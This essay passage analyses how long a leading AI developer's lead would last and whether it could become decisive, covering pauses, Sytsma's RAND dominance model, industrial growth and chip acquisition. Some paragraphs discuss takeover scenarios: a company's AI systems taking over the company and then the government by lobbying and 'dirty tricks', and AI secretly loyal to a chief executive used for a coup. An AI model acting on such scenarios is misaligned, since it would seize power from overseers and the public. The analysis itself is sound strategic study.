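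Anthropic's recent steps are some evidence that a leader will accept delays, and Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. But by Lifland's estimates these delays are small, so they show little about whether Anthropic would give up two months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes six more generations of Claude will follow once AI is improving itself. Even if each wait caused a full 14 days of delay, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

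Scientific American reported that when Anthropic earlier raised the idea of a global slowdown or pause, it wanted the leading companies to take part and to be able to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down. Whatever Anthropic's motives, the condition makes sense, because if two companies both stop for two months, the leader keeps its lead over the other, though both lose two months to anyone who carries on.

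A leader willing to slow down could still misjudge how long it has. Suppose it believes it is three months ahead, but the true figure is equally likely to be one, three or five months. Its estimate is right on average, yet it would lose first place one time in three if it paused for two months. It might not find out until afterwards, because a follower can use a new model internally for weeks before releasing it. A cautious leader would plan around the low end of its estimate. Between American companies the low end is zero, so none of them could pause alone without risking its position. But a leader that underestimates its lead might skip safety work that it had time for.

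A company that can't pause without losing its lead could stop anyway, let its rivals overtake it and give them its safety research. The Plan C roadmap calls this option "self-immolation". It would free all of the company's resources for safety and show governments that the company meant its warnings. But its rivals might not use the research well, and the roadmap says chief executives are very unlikely to agree to it.

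## Judging whether the lead lasts and whether it is decisive

Copying shortens the lead in the running example, extra chips can lengthen it, and the pace of research determines how much progress the leader can make in the time that remains. These three cases cover most of the plausible range. In the last column, a year of progress means a tenfold gain in effective compute.

| Case | Calendar lead | Leader's average multiplier | Effective lead | Leader's advantage in effective compute |
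|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 month | 2 | 2 months | 1.5-fold |
| Middle | 3 months | 5 | 15 months | 18-fold |
| Strong | 3 months | 15 | 45 months | 5,600-fold |

In the weak case, copying has cut the lead to a month (a two-month pause would do the same), and research runs only slightly faster than it already does at Anthropic. In the middle case, the leader has enough extra chips to make up for what the follower copies, and research runs at close to the fourfold pace implied by Davidson and Houlden's middle values. The strong case needs almost four years of progress in three months, with no loss to copying. The claim that a four-month lead could be worth three years assumes a slower, ninefold pace, which about two-fifths of Davidson and Houlden's simulation runs reached. About an eighth reached a thirtyfold pace, so the strong case is less likely than not, but still a realistic possibility.

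The multiplier changes the effective lead most. Starting from the middle case, cutting the calendar lead to one month leaves an effective lead of 5 months, and cutting the multiplier to 2 leaves 6, so the downside is similar for both inputs. But raising the multiplier to 15 adds 30 months, and the calendar lead would have to grow to nine months to add as much. The multiplier does not affect how long the follower takes to catch up, which depends most on copying.

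### What would make a lead decisive

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would make complete world domination possible. As Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a project with this advantage might be too cautious or too ethical to attempt domination, or it might try and fail. Under the stricter definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), the leader must also be able to keep its position indefinitely.

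Which measure of the lead matters depends partly on whether dominance requires reaching a certain level of AI or being far enough ahead of everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that many people who want to race assume that reaching a certain level is enough, so that the first project to get there would dominate even a rival one level behind. They find it at least as plausible that AI at level 30 would dominate AI at level 15 but not AI at level 29.

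If dominance requires reaching a fixed level of capability, the leader's advantage depends only on how long it has before the follower reaches that level too, and the size of the effective lead doesn't matter. If dominance instead requires a large gap over the follower, the effective lead matters too. For example, if the gap has to be five years of progress, a leader in the middle case never becomes dominant, however good its systems become, because it is only 15 months ahead. On either view the leader needs enough calendar time to act, so a huge effective lead may not be decisive if it lasts only a few weeks.

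The American monopoly on atomic bombs is a useful test because it lasted four years. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities might only have prompted it to take the rest of Europe. The United States also had few bombs at first, so it is not clear that its monopoly would have been decisive.

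### Companies and countries

In a passage that Kokotajlo quotes, Paul Christiano agrees that a leading country might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. He thinks this is plausible for a major power but not for a company, and he expects it to take less and less time if progress accelerates.

Size is one reason for treating companies differently. In the 2014 reading group, Christiano considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. If it became 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and even a 10,000-fold gain would give it only a modest share of world output. He thought a state was more likely to seize such a company's assets than the company was to get away with taking everyone else's.

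AI companies have grown a lot since then. In early 2026 Anthropic was spending about $18 billion a year on compute, so it would need a gain of about 560-fold, not 10,000-fold, to reach the same $10 trillion a year. Christiano also allowed for an exception, in which AI research suddenly becomes far more valuable than other resources and a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. A software intelligence explosion might have roughly that effect.

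Kokotajlo replies that a company wouldn't have to fight its government, because it could gain control of the government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks. He usually imagines that the company's own AI systems have already taken over the company. A human chief executive might attempt something similar. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. A company could build AI systems secretly loyal to its chief executive, then wait for the army to adopt them.

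That plan depends more on the company's lead over the officials who inspect its systems than on its lead over its rivals. The two leads are connected, since officials could use a rival's AI to look for hidden loyalties if it were nearly as good as the company's. An army would also probably take longer than three months to hand over enough weapons to AI for a coup to work.

### RAND's model of economic dominance

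A leader might also come to dominate by growing faster than everyone else. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, models two economic blocs, one of which starts ahead in AI. Sytsma calls an advantage decisive if it keeps widening and the follower can't realistically restore the balance, barring a large outside shock.

The model tracks three gaps between the blocs: how good their AI is (technology), how widely they use it (deployment), and how much hardware they have to run it. The gaps are logarithms, so if a gap doubles, a leader that was twice as far along as the follower becomes four times as far along. After the initial head start, the technology gap changes like this:

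yearly change in technology gap = self-feedback × technology gap + learning × deployment gap

(Sytsma uses λ for self-feedback, not for the parallel-work exponent.) With self-feedback of −0.14 and no learning (improvement in AI that comes from using it widely), the gap halves in about five years. With self-feedback of +0.25, it doubles in a little under three years. Better technology also increases deployment, up to the limit of the available hardware, and a richer bloc can buy more hardware. These loops can widen the gap even if self-feedback is negative.

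Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, drawing most inputs at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded to productivity either quickly or slowly. A head start here is a period in which the leader gains in all three areas for reasons outside the model, so a three-month head start differs from a three-month calendar lead. A three-month head start puts the leader at most about 28% ahead in each area, and a 24-month one puts it up to about seven times ahead.

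The table shows the outcomes after 20 years, with fast investment first and slow investment second.

| Head start | Gap closes | Gap widens, but income gap stays below 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 34% / 38% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 27% / 33% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 23% / 34% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 16% / 21% | 62% / 58% |

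These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, above all the range for self-feedback, so they don't mean that a three-month head start has a roughly 40% chance of leading to hundredfold dominance. Sytsma drew self-feedback evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed that a technology lead reinforces itself. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold income gap, 1,942 were in this group. Nearly four-fifths of the runs with positive self-feedback reached that gap, compared with about 5% of the others.

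Sytsma calculates the top of the range from the pace of AI software progress. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms. If automation made the leader's software progress four times as fast, that rate would rise by 4.2. Sytsma assumes that half of this increase improves the quality of technology in the broad sense, and that a quarter of that half persists as a gap once the follower has imitated what it can. This gives 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. There is some evidence for the first assumption, but Sytsma gives none for the second. If only a tenth persisted instead of a quarter, the top of the range would be 0.21, and about 40% of the runs would have positive self-feedback instead of 63%.

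The bigger problem is that Sytsma applies this advantage for 20 years. The calculation describes a leader that has automated AI research while the follower hasn't, which is true for only three months in the running example. The model also multiplies the calculated advantage by the current gap, so a leader that is further ahead pulls away faster. Accelerating research could justify this for a while, but software would probably approach its limits long before the 20 years were over.

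Some of the other results also follow from how Sytsma built the model. The gap closes in about 20% of runs however long the head start is, because in equations of this kind the feedback strengths determine whether a gap grows, regardless of its starting size. In some of the runs where the gap widens, it widens very little. Where the income gap stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

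In the model, dominance without an intelligence explosion is possible but rare. Without positive self-feedback, 80 runs reached a hundredfold gap because the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware, and only two did so through learning and deployment alone. Even with positive self-feedback, the leader took about ten years on average to become a hundred times richer, and the other routes took longer.

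Sytsma then tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times richer. The first restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains, which slows its research. The second keeps the leader's AI out of foreign markets, for example through technical standards and procurement rules. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have appeared within 20 years.

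| Policy | Strength | Prevented, positive self-feedback | Prevented, no positive self-feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting chips and research | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Limiting foreign markets | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When strong restrictions on chips and research failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, they delayed it by an average of 1.3 years with positive self-feedback and 6.9 years without it. Restrictions worked better when they started earlier. With positive self-feedback, strong restrictions prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if they started while the leader's advantage was still small.

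Again, much of this comes from the assumptions. Even the strong restrictions lower self-feedback by only 0.06, while its positive values average 0.25, so the restrictions could rarely have turned a self-reinforcing lead into one that faded. A policy that slowed the leader's research more might do much better. The right-hand column also rests on only about 80 runs. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace all human labour and stays under control, and leaves open whether economic dominance would bring political or military dominance.

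### From better software to power

A leader with much better software still has to use it to build robots and factories. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. At that rate, three extra months of building would give the leader 19% more robots and factories than a follower that started with the same number. If output doubled every month, the leader would have eight times as many as the follower. An effective lead of four years in software would add to this advantage only if it also let the leader build faster.

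*The industrial explosion* gives two reasons to expect physical growth to lag behind software. Robot technology improves more slowly, perhaps doubling in efficiency every one to four years, and robots take longer to make more robots than AI takes to make better AI.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a company that acquires $1 trillion of machines, factories and other physical capital and tries to outproduce the rest of the world, which has $400 trillion. If the company's stock doubles every month, it overtakes the rest of the world in nine months. If its lead in AI lasts only three months, the stock would have to double every ten or eleven days to overtake in that time. At one doubling a year, the company would have $1.2 trillion when the follower caught up with its AI. Forethought originally doubted that capital would double monthly soon after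 AI reached human level, but later decided that fast enough growth was more plausible after a software intelligence explosion.

The same difficulty applies to weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Suppose a new drone normally takes a year to design and another year to test and put into production. If AI did the design work instantly, the leader would have the drone after one year and the follower three months later, so the leader would have only three months' production to fight with. Situational Awareness compares a lead of one to three years on superintelligence with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. But the coalition had already deployed its better aircraft and tanks, while a country with a three-month lead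 in AI research might have nothing comparable.

Cyberattacks are the main exception, because they need no factories. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate among the proposed routes to dominance. One of Kokotajlo's commenters calls an overwhelming advantage in a single important capability "tall", as opposed to a "broad" advantage across many. A leader could probably use a tall advantage in hacking more quickly than one in any other capability. But a leader that used it against a nuclear power would risk retaliation against its own cities if the attack failed, and nobody has ever tried such an attack at full scale.

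#### Whether AI research carries over to other fields

The leader's advantage may also be smaller in other fields than in AI research. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that an isolated data centre offers little to practise on except code and AI research. Written advice about a task is not a record of someone doing it. Reed doubts, for instance, that any AI company has much data on which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. AI that learns more from each example would still need some examples to learn from.

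Reed doesn't think simulations would solve the problem either, because researchers can't tell whether a simulated test is any good without access to the real task. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on the SWE-Bench benchmark. Some information, such as what voters or customers will choose, doesn't exist until someone offers them a choice. Reed concludes that superintelligence in most fields will require slow and expensive use of AI throughout the economy.

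If this is right, a leader in the strong case could be almost four years ahead in AI research but only a few months ahead in running an industry or a military campaign. A leader that kept its best models to itself to prevent copying would also lose both income and the practice those models need.

Reed's argument is much weaker where a computer can check the answer. Binder notes that AI has begun producing original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that the US government temporarily put Claude Fable 5 under export controls because of its hacking ability. Reed's objection may therefore not apply to a lead in cyberattack. Reed also seems too pessimistic about AI that learns on the job. Reed doubts researchers could develop it without a wide range of real problems to test it on, but customers already bring AI companies such problems every day.

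#### What rivals might do in the meantime

Other countries might not wait for the leader to finish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that a state facing domination would consider sabotage or even missile strikes on the leader's data centres, either of which could stop the leader's progress almost at once. This danger exists even if the leader's advantage isn't real. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls the capabilities behind a decisive advantage speculative, but warns that foreign governments might be extremely concerned about them anyway.

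Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a leader has a decisive advantage only if it controls its own AI. An intelligence explosion makes a large lead more likely, but also makes it more likely that nobody controls the AI. The strong case is therefore less favourable to the leader than one would expect from its 45 months.

### Exchanging a short lead for something that lasts

A leader could get round some of these limits by using its software lead to acquire chips, money or favourable rules before the follower catches up. Forethought suggests that the first company to automate AI research might buy most of the world's AI chips. Its better products would attract investors, and its better algorithms would let it earn more from each chip, so it could outbid its rivals.

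Even a weak lead could become durable this way. Suppose the leader is only one month ahead but uses that month to secure twice the follower's research compute. That advantage adds 0.41 months of lead per month of research, so after a year the follower would need about six more months to reach the level the leader had by then, if it copied nothing. The obstacle is supply, since rivals have contracts for their chips and would see the price rising. A company with a month's lead might be able to rent a few large data centres, but hardly most of the world's chips.

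Rules could protect a lead without further research. Forethought describes a company that lobbies for regulation in its favour, fights antitrust cases and makes the government so dependent on its services that breaking it up would be damaging. Each would probably take longer than three months, so the company would have to start well before it automated its research. Exclusive deals are quicker. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a leader could buy up rare minerals, chip materials or good sites for power stations before others realised how valuable they were.

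A country has more resources. Forethought argues that if growth keeps accelerating, a bloc with more than half of world output could outgrow everyone else, even if the others traded freely among themselves. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and together with its allies it already produces more than half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar change would take the United States to about 70%. A country that dominated the world economy could then make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, where nearly all of the sun's energy goes.

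The objection that Forethought finds most convincing is that technology spreads. AI would be most profitable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell their AI to, say, German manufacturers, and many of the new robots would end up in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that made the United States richer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also questions whether early leaders can rely on their size and capital, because efficiency gains let competitors reach the frontier with far fewer resources.

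One commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that fully automated research would be so much easier to keep secret that even a small country could outgrow the world, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The commenter's estimate of the head start needed is "Years definitely, months maybe". The condition would be hard to meet, because a small country would need other countries' chips and raw materials throughout, and they could stop selling as soon as they saw it pulling ahead.
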